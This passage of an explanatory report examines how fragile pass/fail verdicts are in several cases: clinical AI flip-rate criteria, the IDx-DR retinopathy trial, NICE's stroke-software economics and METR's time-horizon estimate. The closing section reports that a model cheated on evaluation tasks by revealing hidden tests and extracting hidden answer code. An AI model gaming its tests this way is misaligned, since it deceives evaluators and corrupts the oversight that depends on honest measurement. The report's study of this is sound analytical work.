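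Kim's theorem concerns small changes. Let t be the size of the change, and suppose it moves each patient's score by t × v, where v can differ between patients. Someone just below the threshold flips if the upward movement is larger than the gap, and someone just above it flips if the downward movement is. Adding up these patients gives

flip rate ≈ t × ∫ |v| h(0, v) dv,

where h(0, v) is the density of patients who are exactly at the threshold and move at rate v. If the movement is unrelated to the score, this simplifies to

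flip rate ≈ density of scores at the threshold × average size of the movement.

With 3.6% of patients in a band 0.10 wide, the density is 0.36, and an average movement of 0.02 would flip about 0.7% of decisions. If the band held 15% of patients, the most that S2 allows, the density would be 1.5 and the same movement would flip 3%. At that density, an average movement of just over 0.033 would exceed the 5% limit.

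A hospital could therefore lower its flip rate by moving the operating threshold to a value that few patients' scores are close to. This would not make the scores any steadier, and the new threshold might flag the wrong patients.

### When the approval itself is fragile

The synthetic tool's decisions about patients flipped at an average rate of 6.4%, and the tool failed R1. Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the limit to test how secure that failure was. The tool failed at limits from 2.5% to 5% and passed at 7.5% and 10%. They tested no limits between 5.8% and 7.0%, where the result would be inconclusive because the limit would fall within the interval around the flip rate. The tool would therefore still fail if the limit rose by up to about 16%, from 5% to 5.8%.

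The NHANES result for S1 is much closer to the 10% limit. A rate of 9.8% is 80 of 820 patients, and three more would have put it over. Resampling the patients is a Monte Carlo test of this result, and the width of the published interval suggests that roughly 40% of resamples would exceed 10%. A gate based only on the measured value would have passed the tool on this criterion.

This second kind of fragility depends directly on the number of patients tested. The BRFSS model flips 3.6% of decisions, more than any other model that passes R1, but its pass is secure because, with 8,978 records, its interval ends at 3.9%. The heart disease model has only 61 test patients, and its interval runs from 4.1% to 12.3%.

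These intervals account for uncertainty from the sample of patients but not from the choice of data changes, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. The synthetic tool's measured flip rate is below 5% for both age changes and above 5% for both kinds of noise, so testing with only the age changes would give a different result from testing with only the noise. Adding three more changes as mild as the mildest one would lower the average flip rate to about 4.7%.

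None of this would have changed the overall outcome in any of the seven data sets, because every model failed or was inconclusive on at least one criterion other than R1. The synthetic tool's result on R1 depends on the choice of data changes, but the tool is rejected regardless because it also fails S1 at every limit from 5% to 15%.

### Changes that have no effect

A flip rate of zero may mean that the tool is stable or that the test never changed anything. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that the second happened in their own work. They altered the questions in five safety benchmarks to measure how much the scores of two language models changed. One alteration was meant to relabel the multiple-choice options, but the program wrote the new labels to a field that the scoring code never read, so on two of the benchmarks the model received every question unchanged.

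They checked for this, but used the output of an older program that did read the field. The check gave the share of unchanged questions as only 0.2% and 1.8%, when the true figure was 100% for both.

While repairing the code, Li and colleagues introduced another fault with a similar symptom. The new scorer for a toxic language benchmark looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. Usually neither was there, so the scorer gave a default answer, and changes to wording and layout had a measured effect of exactly zero. They found the fault only by reading the underlying probabilities. Their single case study cannot show how common such faults are.

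The same thing could easily happen with patient data. Suppose a tester multiplies patients' ages by 1.05 after another program has sorted the patients into age groups, and the tool reads only the groups. Every score stays the same, and the tool passes both R1 and R2. One failed change can be enough to bring the average flip rate below the limit. If the heavier noise had silently failed on the synthetic patients, the rate would have been about 3.9% instead of 6.4%. Resampling the patients would only repeat the false zeros.

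Li and colleagues recommend comparing the original and altered inputs at the point where the scorer reads them, and withholding the result if 20% or more are identical. That limit is harder to apply to clinical records, because the inputs will also be identical if a hospital's software correctly converts units before passing a value to the tool. The tester has to trace the change from the record to the tool and find where it disappeared.

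As another safeguard, the tester can make a change that should matter, such as raising a patient's age from 50 to 85, and confirm that the score moves. The tester should look at the score itself. In the faulty toxicity scorer, changes meant to reverse the correct answer registered an effect of 0.2 because the answer key changed while the scorer's default answer stayed the same.

Comparing inputs before and after a perturbation would not catch every weak test, because noise can change an input without changing the model's score. Most of the 14 inputs in the 2023 NHIS data are categories, such as whether a person has had a stroke. If a decision tree splits a yes-or-no field halfway between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 will almost never push a value across the split. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not report how often each perturbation changed a score in the public data sets,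 so noise too weak to affect the models may explain some of the low flip rates.

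## The FDA's authorisation of an autonomous eye-screening system

In a clinical trial, a verdict can also be fragile because some patients finish without a usable result, as 73 people did in the trial behind IDx-DR. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care practice take the photographs, and the software detects disease that needs a specialist, finds none, or reports that the images are too poor to use. It is a separate product from the Google retinopathy system that Brown scored from public documents. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial. The FDA gives its reasons in its decision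 summary, DEN180001. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page on a site that republishes FDA device records, reproduces the summary in full.

### The trial

IDx, which made the system, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on the trial's design. Ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. An outside contractor kept the software locked so that IDx could not adjust it during the trial.

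The readers' majority grade served as the truth. By that standard, 198 of the 819 patients with complete results had more than mild retinopathy, a category that included swelling near the centre of the retina, and 621 did not. The trial measured the software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared).

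Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of disease. Including them might have made the measured specificity higher or lower than in ordinary practice, so the analysis plan included a correction.

### A target of 85% and a test against 75%

For sensitivity, the trial's null hypothesis was that the true value lay below 75%, and the alternative was 85%. For specificity, the corresponding figures were 77.5% and 82.5%. The trial would succeed only if it rejected both null hypotheses, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. In the report's terms, this is a conjunctive gate with two features, and each score must exceed its threshold by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

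| | Null hypothesis | Target | Estimate | 95% interval | Lower end against null | Lower end against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 6.8 points above | 3.2 points below |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 10.8 points above | 5.8 points above |

The trial rejected both null hypotheses comfortably. But Abràmoff and colleagues also describe 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity as "superiority endpoints" that the system exceeded, and the FDA calls them performance thresholds in its decision summary. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above its target, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, even though the estimate is higher. The trial therefore showed that sensitivity was above 75%, but the true figure could still be 82% or 83%.

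An estimate above a target is weak evidence that the true value is above it. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would score 85% or more in about half of all trials of this size. The software detected 173 of 198 cases, a raw sensitivity of 87.4%. It would have needed 179 detections to put the lower end of its confidence interval above 85%, according to an exact binomial calculation made for this report.

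If the software had missed five more of the 198 patients, its sensitivity would have been 84.8%, below the target. If it had missed 12 more instead of five, the result would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%.

The definition of disease also affects the margin. The main analysis identified swelling from photographs alone. Abràmoff and colleagues repeated it using both photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, which revealed swelling the photographs had not shown. Sensitivity fell to 85.9%, reducing the margin over the target from 2.2 percentage points to 0.9.

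### The 73 patients without a usable result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed every procedure. The Wisconsin centre could not provide a complete grade for 40 of them, so the software's results for them could not be checked. For another 33, the centre gave a grade but the software reported that the images were too poor. The main analysis left out all 73 without estimating their missing results.

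Excluding patients can bias the results if they differ from the rest, and these patients did. About 48% had clouding of the lens, or a lens that could not be graded, compared with 10% of the patients in the analysis. A cloudy lens makes the retina harder to photograph and could also make disease harder for the software to detect. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference by race, although 47% of the excluded patients were Black, compared with 28% of the others. That gap would be significant in a simple comparison of the two shares.

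The trial did account for the software's refusals in its "imageability" rate, the share of graded patients for whom the software gave a disease result. This was 96.1%, or 819 of 852. Even a high rate does not show how the software would have performed on the 33 patients for whom it gave no result.

### Assuming the worst

Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis that assumed the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%) and specificity to 89.8% (interval 85.9% to 92.7%).

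In the worst case, sensitivity is therefore 4.3 points below the 85% target, and even the top of its interval is below 85%. Sensitivity is still above the null-hypothesis value of 75%, and Abràmoff and colleagues conclude on that basis that the result holds. Specificity exceeds both the target and the null value.

The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes the analysis differently, saying it assumed that 35 ungraded patients all had the disease. That cannot be the whole calculation, because adding only people with the disease would leave specificity unchanged, and specificity fell by 0.9 points.

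Neither account includes the 33 patients whose images the software rejected. Abràmoff and colleagues report that ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, which is also below the target.

The company's later application to the FDA leads to a different result. In 2021 the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, applied for clearance of a new version of the software, and the FDA cleared it in 2022. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the company's summary of that application, which includes a reanalysis of the trial images. Of the 850 patients available for the reanalysis, 31 had images that the original version could not use. The published totals imply that only five of these patients had the disease. The worst case is then 173 out of 203, or 85.2%, just above the target. Two patients dropped out of the data between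 the two analyses, which cannot explain a difference of five between the counts. Whether the original software meets 85% in this worst case depends on which count is correct.

### Finding the tipping point

A worst-case analysis tests only the most damaging assumption, while a tipping-point analysis makes the assumption worse in steps and records where the conclusion changes. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which covers missing patient questionnaires, recommends tipping-point analysis because analysts usually cannot find out why data are missing, but can work out how wrong their assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. For outcomes such as test scores, analysts can fill in the missing values and then make them gradually worse, as *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes for two drug trials.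 For yes-or-no outcomes, they can change the assumed outcome for one patient at a time.

The table does this for IDx-DR's sensitivity. It is a calculation made here from the published counts, not an analysis by IDx or the FDA. Each step assumes that one more ungraded patient had the disease and that the software missed it. After k steps,

sensitivity = 173 / (198 + k).

| Extra missed cases (k) | Detected, out of all with disease | Sensitivity | Lower end of exact 95% interval |
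|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 173 of 203 | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| 6 | 173 of 204 | 84.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 173 of 208 | 83.2% | 77.4% |
| 15 | 173 of 213 | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| 16 | 173 of 214 | 80.8% | 74.9% |

The estimate falls below 85% with the sixth extra missed case. The test against 75% fails at the sixteenth, or at the seventeenth with a slightly less cautious interval formula. The 75% conclusion therefore holds with many more missed cases than the 85% one, although both come from the same trial and the same missing patients.

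The published worst case is almost exactly at the second tipping point. Its sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 16 extra missed cases, presumably because the software found no disease in 16 of the ungraded patients. The exact interval for 173 out of 214 starts at 74.9%, while the published one starts at 76.7%. The null hypothesis may survive the worst case, but by a smaller margin than the published interval suggests.

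The specificity result is much more robust. Bringing the raw figure of 556 out of 621 below 82.5% would take 53 extra false alarms, but only 40 patients were ungraded.

The next step is to judge whether the tipping point is plausible. If the disease was as common among the 40 ungraded patients as among the rest, about ten had it. To bring the overall estimate below 85%, the software would have had to miss seven of those ten, although it missed only one in eight elsewhere. To fail the test against 75%, it would have had to miss every case among the 40, and there would have had to be at least 16. The second scenario is far-fetched. The first is unlikely but conceivable, since eyes that are hard for experts to grade may also be hard for software.

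Sensitivity is lower when both groups of missing patients are included. With 16 missed cases among the ungraded patients and ten among those with rejected images, it is 173 out of 224, or 77%, and the interval extends well below 75%. The interval also extends below 75% if only five of the patients with rejected images had the disease. A reviewer who assumed the worst case for every missing patient would have to conclude that the trial failed.

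### Why the FDA could still approve

Such a reviewer would reject many useful devices, because the worst case counts every unknown result against the system. It also treats a rejected image as a missed diagnosis. In practice, the software reports to the operator that it has no result, and under the FDA's label the practice should then retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist.

If the practice refers them all, the patients with disease reach a specialist and the healthy patients make an unnecessary visit. With the counts from Abràmoff and colleagues, the combined sensitivity of the software and the referral rule would be 183 out of 208, or 88.0%, and the specificity would be 556 out of 644, or 86.3%, both of which meet their targets. The same ten patients can therefore lower sensitivity to below 85% or raise it, depending on what happens after the software gives no result.

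The FDA also had to decide whether the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, which a threshold alone could not settle. In the decision summary, it reasoned that screening in primary care would reach more people and catch disease while treatment could still save their sight. The main risk was a missed case, which the agency judged acceptable because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings could still find it, and because patients should still see an eye specialist as usual. A false alarm leads to an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

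Most of the software's 25 misses were in people with less advanced disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, and 47 of the 51 whose photographs or scans showed it.

The alternative to the software was often no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a sensitivity of 80.7% look less alarming.

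In 2022, the FDA cleared a new version of the system even though its worst-case sensitivity was below the original trial's 85% target. The new version detected 171 of 195 cases among patients with usable images, a sensitivity of 87.7%. Counting rejected images as errors reduced this to 171 of 203, or 84.2%. The FDA cleared it because this type of application requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the two versions performed similarly.

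The tipping point still matters because it shows how much of the case for approval depends on the sensitivity estimate and how much on the safeguards around it. If practices ignored the instruction to refer patients who got no result, or if patients took a negative result as a reason to skip later screenings, the regulator would have weaker reasons for tolerating a low worst case, even with the same trial numbers.

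### What the FDA asks for now

The software has changed since the 2018 trial, and FDA's *TPLC* database now lists products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the device class created for IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE's system in more than 1,200 patients.

The FDA's most detailed recommendations on uncertainty in AI devices are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026 and does not bind companies. The agency asks companies to state their success criteria and hypotheses in advance, justify the criteria clinically, and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. A company following this advice would have to make clear whether 85% was the minimum for the estimate, the minimum for the lower end of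 its confidence interval, or a value used to plan the size of the trial.

The FDA asks companies to describe how uncertain the reference standard is and what they will do when it gives an unclear result or none. It also asks them to explain how they treated missing data in the test set and to show that this matches what the device does in use. For example, excluding a blurred photograph from a test is easier to defend if the device would also reject it in a clinic.

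The draft also recommends testing, where feasible, whether the device gives consistent results on repeated use. IDx did this in 2018 by photographing 24 people ten times each, with different operators and cameras. The software produced the same result every time for 23 of them and a different result once for the other. The FDA's summary reports this as 99.6% agreement across 235 usable sets of images. However, repeated images of one person are not independent, and one inconsistent patient in 24 is compatible with a true rate of inconsistent patients as high as 21%.

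FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a company plans before it makes them. The draft recommends a table that accounts for every person enrolled, which is more useful for filling the gaps in the IDx-DR record. A complete table would show whether the reading centre failed to grade 35 patients or 40, and whether the software could not use images from five or ten people with the disease.

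## NICE's assessment of AI software for stroke scans

The FDA weighed the benefits of IDx-DR against its risks without assigning a monetary value to either. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, also considers whether the expected health gain is worth the money. Its committees compare the cost per unit of health gained with a threshold, and Monte Carlo tests of that comparison are routine. One such test informed NICE's 2024 guidance on AI software that helps clinicians read brain scans after a suspected stroke.

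### From a ratio to net benefit

The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which NICE describes as combining length and quality of life. Analysts multiply each year of life by a utility, which is 1 for full health, 0 for death and negative for states people rate as worse than death. Ten years at a utility of 0.6 equal 6 QALYs.

If a technology costs ΔC more per patient than current care and adds ΔE QALYs, its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is

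ICER = ΔC / ΔE.

When NICE assessed the stroke software, its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes how committees applied this range to medicines. An ICER below £20,000 favoured a recommendation, and one above £30,000 counted against it. For ICERs in between, committees also considered other factors, such as uncertainty.

The ratio is awkward in a Monte Carlo test because costs and health gains can both be negative. A technology that costs £100 more and adds 0.01 QALYs has an ICER of £10,000. So does one that saves £100 and loses 0.01 QALYs, but at a threshold of £20,000 only the first is worth having. Analysts avoid the problem by rearranging the comparison. When ΔE is positive, the ICER is below a threshold λ if ΔC is less than λ × ΔE, which is the same as saying that

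net benefit = λ × ΔE − ΔC

is above zero. Net benefit keeps its meaning when ΔE is negative. At £20,000 per QALY, the first technology has a net benefit of £100 and the second of −£100.

### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Health economists call their version of the Monte Carlo test probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They draw all the uncertain inputs at once from their distributions, and repeat this thousands of times.

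1. Run the economic model for both options on each draw, and record ΔC and ΔE.
2. Choose a threshold, calculate the net benefit of each draw, and find the share of draws in which it is positive. This share is the probability that the technology is cost-effective.
3. Recalculate the share at other thresholds, using the same draws, and plot it against the threshold. The result is the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

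Here is an invented example with five draws.

| Draw | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Net benefit at £20,000 | Net benefit at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60 | 0.010 | £140 | £240 |
| 2 | −£100 | 0.020 | £500 | £700 |
| 3 | £50 | 0.002 | −£10 | £10 |
| 4 | £80 | −0.004 | −£160 | −£200 |
| 5 | £110 | −0.001 | −£130 | −£140 |
| Average | £40 | 0.0054 | £68 | £122 |

The acceptability curve is at 40% for a threshold of £20,000 and 60% for £30,000. The ICER, the average cost divided by the average health gain, is about £7,400. At £20,000 the technology is not cost-effective in three out of five draws, but its average net benefit is positive because the health gain in the second draw is so large.

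### The stroke model

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot in a procedure called thrombectomy if someone spots the blockage on a scan of the blood vessels. The software marks possible blockages for a clinician to check.

Westwood, Ramaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for analysing CT brain scans*, assessed the evidence for NICE and built an economic model of this use that compares clinicians working alone with clinicians using a hypothetical average product. The model follows patients for 90 days and then year by year for life, through seven levels of disability from no symptoms to death. Among patients with a suspected blockage, 46.1% have one, and 41.2% of those are eligible for thrombectomy. If clinicians miss an eligible patient's blockage, that patient gets no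 thrombectomy and on average ends up more disabled. In the model, a false alarm costs £559 but does no harm, because a specialist would notice the error before operating.

The model needed an estimate of how much the software improves a clinician's accuracy. Westwood and colleagues found 22 studies, but none measured the accuracy of clinicians using the software. Some tested the software alone, but software that misses the same blockages as the clinician doesn't improve the clinician's accuracy. The researchers therefore asked five British clinical experts for the lowest, most likely and highest plausible values, and averaged the answers.

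| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, clinician alone | 83.6% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Sensitivity, clinician with software | 87.8% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| Specificity, clinician alone | 88.0% | 94.6% | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| Specificity, clinician with software | 84.8% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 93.8% |

The means come from the distribution that Westwood and colleagues fitted to the answers, in which

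mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

The experts' most likely values for sensitivity with and without the software differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but the means differ by 1.1. About 60% of the difference in means comes from the lowest values, so much of the software's modelled benefit depends on how badly the experts thought unaided clinicians might perform. Averaging the answers also hides disagreement, because the pooled range leaves out the most pessimistic and most optimistic experts' estimates.

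### Ten thousand draws

On average, the software added £8.61 in lifetime costs and 0.0025 QALYs (about one day of full health) per patient. The ICER was £3,380 per QALY, far below the threshold. Net benefit was about £42 per patient at £20,000 per QALY and £68 at £30,000.

The gain per patient is tiny because the software leads to about two extra thrombectomies per 1,000 patients. But each extra thrombectomy adds roughly 1.2 QALYs and saves about £19,000 over a lifetime, mostly by reducing the need for long-term care. These savings offset most of the software's average price of £49 per patient.

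In the 10,000 draws that Westwood and colleagues ran, the software was cost-effective in 53.6% at £20,000 per QALY and 56.2% at £30,000. About 46% and 44% of draws, respectively, therefore reverse the conclusion based on the average, which would make that conclusion fragile by almost any standard.

The experts' ranges account for nearly all of the flips. If only the two sensitivities vary, independently and over the ranges in the table, the software is cost-effective in roughly 56% of draws at £20,000 and 57% at £30,000. Adding uncertainty about everything else in the model barely changes those figures.

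Some of the other inputs had very wide distributions. The average cost of the first 90 days for a patient left with no symptoms was about £3,400, with a 95% interval from £0 to £29,384. That interval seems to reflect the spread between individual patients, which is much wider than the uncertainty about their average. The wide interval made little difference to the verdict because the same cost applied to both options, which treated only about two patients per 1,000 differently.

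The close match with independent draws suggests that the model drew the two sensitivities separately. In about 37% of such draws, the software makes clinicians worse at finding blockages. This could happen if clinicians trust the software when it misses one, but the same clinicians read the scans in both cases, and the experts' averaged estimates were higher with the software at the bottom, middle and top of the range. If the two sensitivities rose and fell together, sensitivity would be 2.8 points higher with the software at the bottom of the 95% intervals and 0.2 points higher at the top. The average net benefit would hardly change, but far fewer draws would flip.

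### How much improvement is enough

Westwood and colleagues also varied one input at a time across its interval. Only the two sensitivities and the share of patients eligible for thrombectomy changed which option produced more QALYs. The eligibility result is partly an artefact, because they assumed that the software doesn't affect who is eligible but varied eligibility for one option while holding it fixed for the other.

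They then tested 20 alternative scenarios, each using one fixed set of values instead of random draws. The table shows the main assumptions and the five most informative scenarios, with net benefit calculated from the published costs and QALYs.

| Scenario | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Net benefit at £20,000 | Net benefit at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | £10 | 0.0027 | £44 | £71 |
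| Software costs £100 per patient | £60 | 0.0027 | −£6 | £21 |
| Sensitivity with software is 96% | −£58 | 0.0073 | £204 | £277 |
| Sensitivity with software is 90% | £158 | −0.0072 | −£302 | −£374 |
| Unaided reader is a neuroradiologist | £172 | −0.0073 | −£318 | −£391 |
| Unaided readers are trainee doctors | −£65 | 0.0077 | £219 | £296 |

The software is rejected at both thresholds in only two of the 20 scenarios, both of which change the accuracy figures. If its price doubles, it is rejected only at the £20,000 threshold. Changing the rate of repeat strokes, the utilities or the number of patients with a blockage never reverses the decision.

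The neuroradiologist scenario is less damaging than it looks because it compares a specialist without the software to an average clinician with it. It raises the accuracy of the unaided reader but leaves the accuracy with software at 94.1%, so it does not test what happens when the specialist uses the software too.

Between the scenarios with 90% and 96% sensitivity, each extra percentage point of sensitivity adds about 0.0024 QALYs and saves £36, for a combined value of about £84 at £20,000 per QALY. The software and its extra false alarms cost about £50, so the software is worth buying if it raises sensitivity by at least 0.6 points, or by just under 0.5 points at £30,000 per QALY. The experts' estimates imply a gain of 1.1 points. If they overestimated the gain by little more than half a point, the verdict at £20,000 would change.

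An earlier model by van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), which Westwood and colleagues used as a starting point, shows the same dependence. It assumed that software would halve the share of missed blockages, from 6% to 3%. With that larger gain, the software saved money and improved health in the model. Neither figure came from measuring clinicians with and without the software.

### Why a 54% chance can be enough

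A trial like the one for IDx-DR requires strong evidence before it rejects a null hypothesis, and a 54% chance of being cost-effective falls far short of that standard. But a health service has to decide whether to use the software before such evidence is available, and either choice may be wrong. If the aim is to get the most health from a budget, the better option is the one with the higher average net benefit, even if the other option is more likely to turn out better.

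Westwood and colleagues calculated the expected loss from each choice, which is the net benefit lost in draws where the other option is better, averaged over all draws. At £20,000 per QALY, the expected loss is £80 per patient with the software and £122 without it. The £42 difference is the software's average net benefit. Dividing each expected loss by the share of draws in which a loss occurs gives the average loss in those draws. The software is better in slightly more than half of the draws, by an average of £228 per patient, and worse in the rest, by an average of £172.

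This reasoning suits a health service that makes many such decisions, because gains on some can offset losses on others. It is weaker if adoption is expensive to reverse, and it fails if the distributions are biased, because averaging 10,000 draws does not remove the bias.

### What further evidence is worth

Value-of-information analysis puts a price on removing the uncertainty. With perfect information, a decision-maker could choose the better option in every draw, adopting the technology when its net benefit is positive and keeping current care when it is negative. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average improvement over making one choice for all draws:

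EVPI = average of max(net benefit, 0) − max(average net benefit, 0).

In the five-draw example at £20,000 per QALY, choosing correctly every time gives an average of (140 + 500)/5, or £128. Always adopting gives £68, so perfect information is worth £60 per patient. For the stroke software, the same calculation gives £122 − £42 = £80, which equals the expected loss from adopting it. Westwood and colleagues assume that 87,635 patients are scanned each year in the UK, so perfect information would be worth £7.0 million a year at £20,000 per QALY and £8.4 million at £30,000.

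These sums are upper limits on the value of research, because any real study leaves some uncertainty. A study that costs more than the EVPI over the period in which its results would be useful cannot pay for itself. Westwood and colleagues also ranked the inputs by how much of the EVPI each accounted for, and the two sensitivities came first. The most valuable study would therefore measure how well clinicians detect blockages with and without the software. However, the EVPI depends on the experts' ranges. If the two sensitivities move together, there is much less uncertainty to remove, and the research is worth correspondingly less.

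*Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* describes a study of this kind, in which 21 NHS clinicians each read 20 scans twice, once with Brainomix's e-CTA software and once without. Sensitivity and specificity both improved with the software. This supports the experts' view that the software helps, but only ten of the scans showed a blockage. The 21 readers therefore made 210 readings of a blockage in each condition, so one changed reading changes sensitivity by almost half a percentage point, nearly as much as the break-even gain. Ten patients are also too few to represent the range of blockages that hospitals see.

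### What the committee recommended

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) allows the NHS to use three products, e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz, while more evidence is collected. A healthcare professional must still review every scan. Ten other products may be used only in research. NICE added Viz to the permitted products in May 2024, after Viz obtained a high enough class of European safety marking.

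The committee accepted expert opinion as a reasonable source when data are scarce, but doubted that the experts' estimates matched accuracy in practice. It called cost-effectiveness uncertain but plausible, because a small rise in thrombectomies would be enough to make the software cost-effective. Two studies had found such a rise after hospitals introduced e-Stroke, although neither could rule out other changes in care as the cause.

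Factors outside the model also influenced the committee. The software was already in use at 99 of England's 107 stroke units, and the committee did not think it appropriate to tell them to stop. It also valued how the products let specialists at another hospital see a scan quickly. The 54% and 56% probabilities do not appear in the published reasons.

NICE based its decisions on individual products more on the evidence for each one than on the model's average. CINA Head cost only £7.08 per scan, so with average accuracy it would have saved money in the model. But NICE restricted it to research because the only study of it had tested the software without a clinician.

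Westwood and colleagues concluded that their analysis gave no evidence for preferring the software to current practice. This is more cautious than the average net benefit might suggest, but it is fair because the result depends on five people's estimates. NICE's conditional approval is also defensible, because on the model's figures each year without the software would cost the equivalent of £3.7 million in net benefit. However, widespread use makes good comparative studies harder to run, as the assessment team warned the committee. The team suggested reanalysing stored scan reports instead.

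### The threshold since April 2026

The standard threshold for technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines, has since risen from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, as NICE (2026) announced in April. The government made the decision, and NICE needed a direction from the health secretary before it could apply the new range.

The increase does not currently cover the stroke guidance, which NICE has moved to its separate HealthTech programme. NICE proposed extending the increase to all its guidance, but in April 2026 it was still waiting for the government to decide. The new range also does not apply to past decisions.

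Applying the new range would not change the verdict, because an ICER of £3,380 is far below both ranges. The average net benefit would be about £55 per patient at £25,000 per QALY and £81 at £35,000. The probability of being cost-effective would rise by only a point or two, because in draws where the software makes patients' health worse, a higher threshold makes the net benefit more negative. Of the 20 scenarios, only the one in which the software costs £100 per patient would change position, because its ICER of £22,072 is within the old range but below the new one.

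## METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

The 10,000 draws in the stroke model varied only the inputs that Westwood and colleagues had given a range, and left out other choices. In June 2026 METR, a Berkeley research group that tests advanced AI models, published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended mainly on one such choice, how to count test runs in which the model cheated. METR was assessing the model partly to judge whether it could fully automate AI research.

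METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is the length of software task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated it at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When AI agents can complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

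METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the time. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t. In its March study of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

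p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 34% of 30-hour tasks. That slope is close to the one METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. On such a flat curve, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

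To compute the 95% interval, METR draws families of similar tasks at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resample. The choice of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, because a model often gets the same result each time it tries a task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third.

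### Three ways to count a cheat

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

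| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval under the standard rule covers an eightfold range. Discarding the cheating attempts multiplies the estimate by about six, and counting them as successes multiplies it by at least 24. Resampling cannot show how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule, because every resample applies the same rule.

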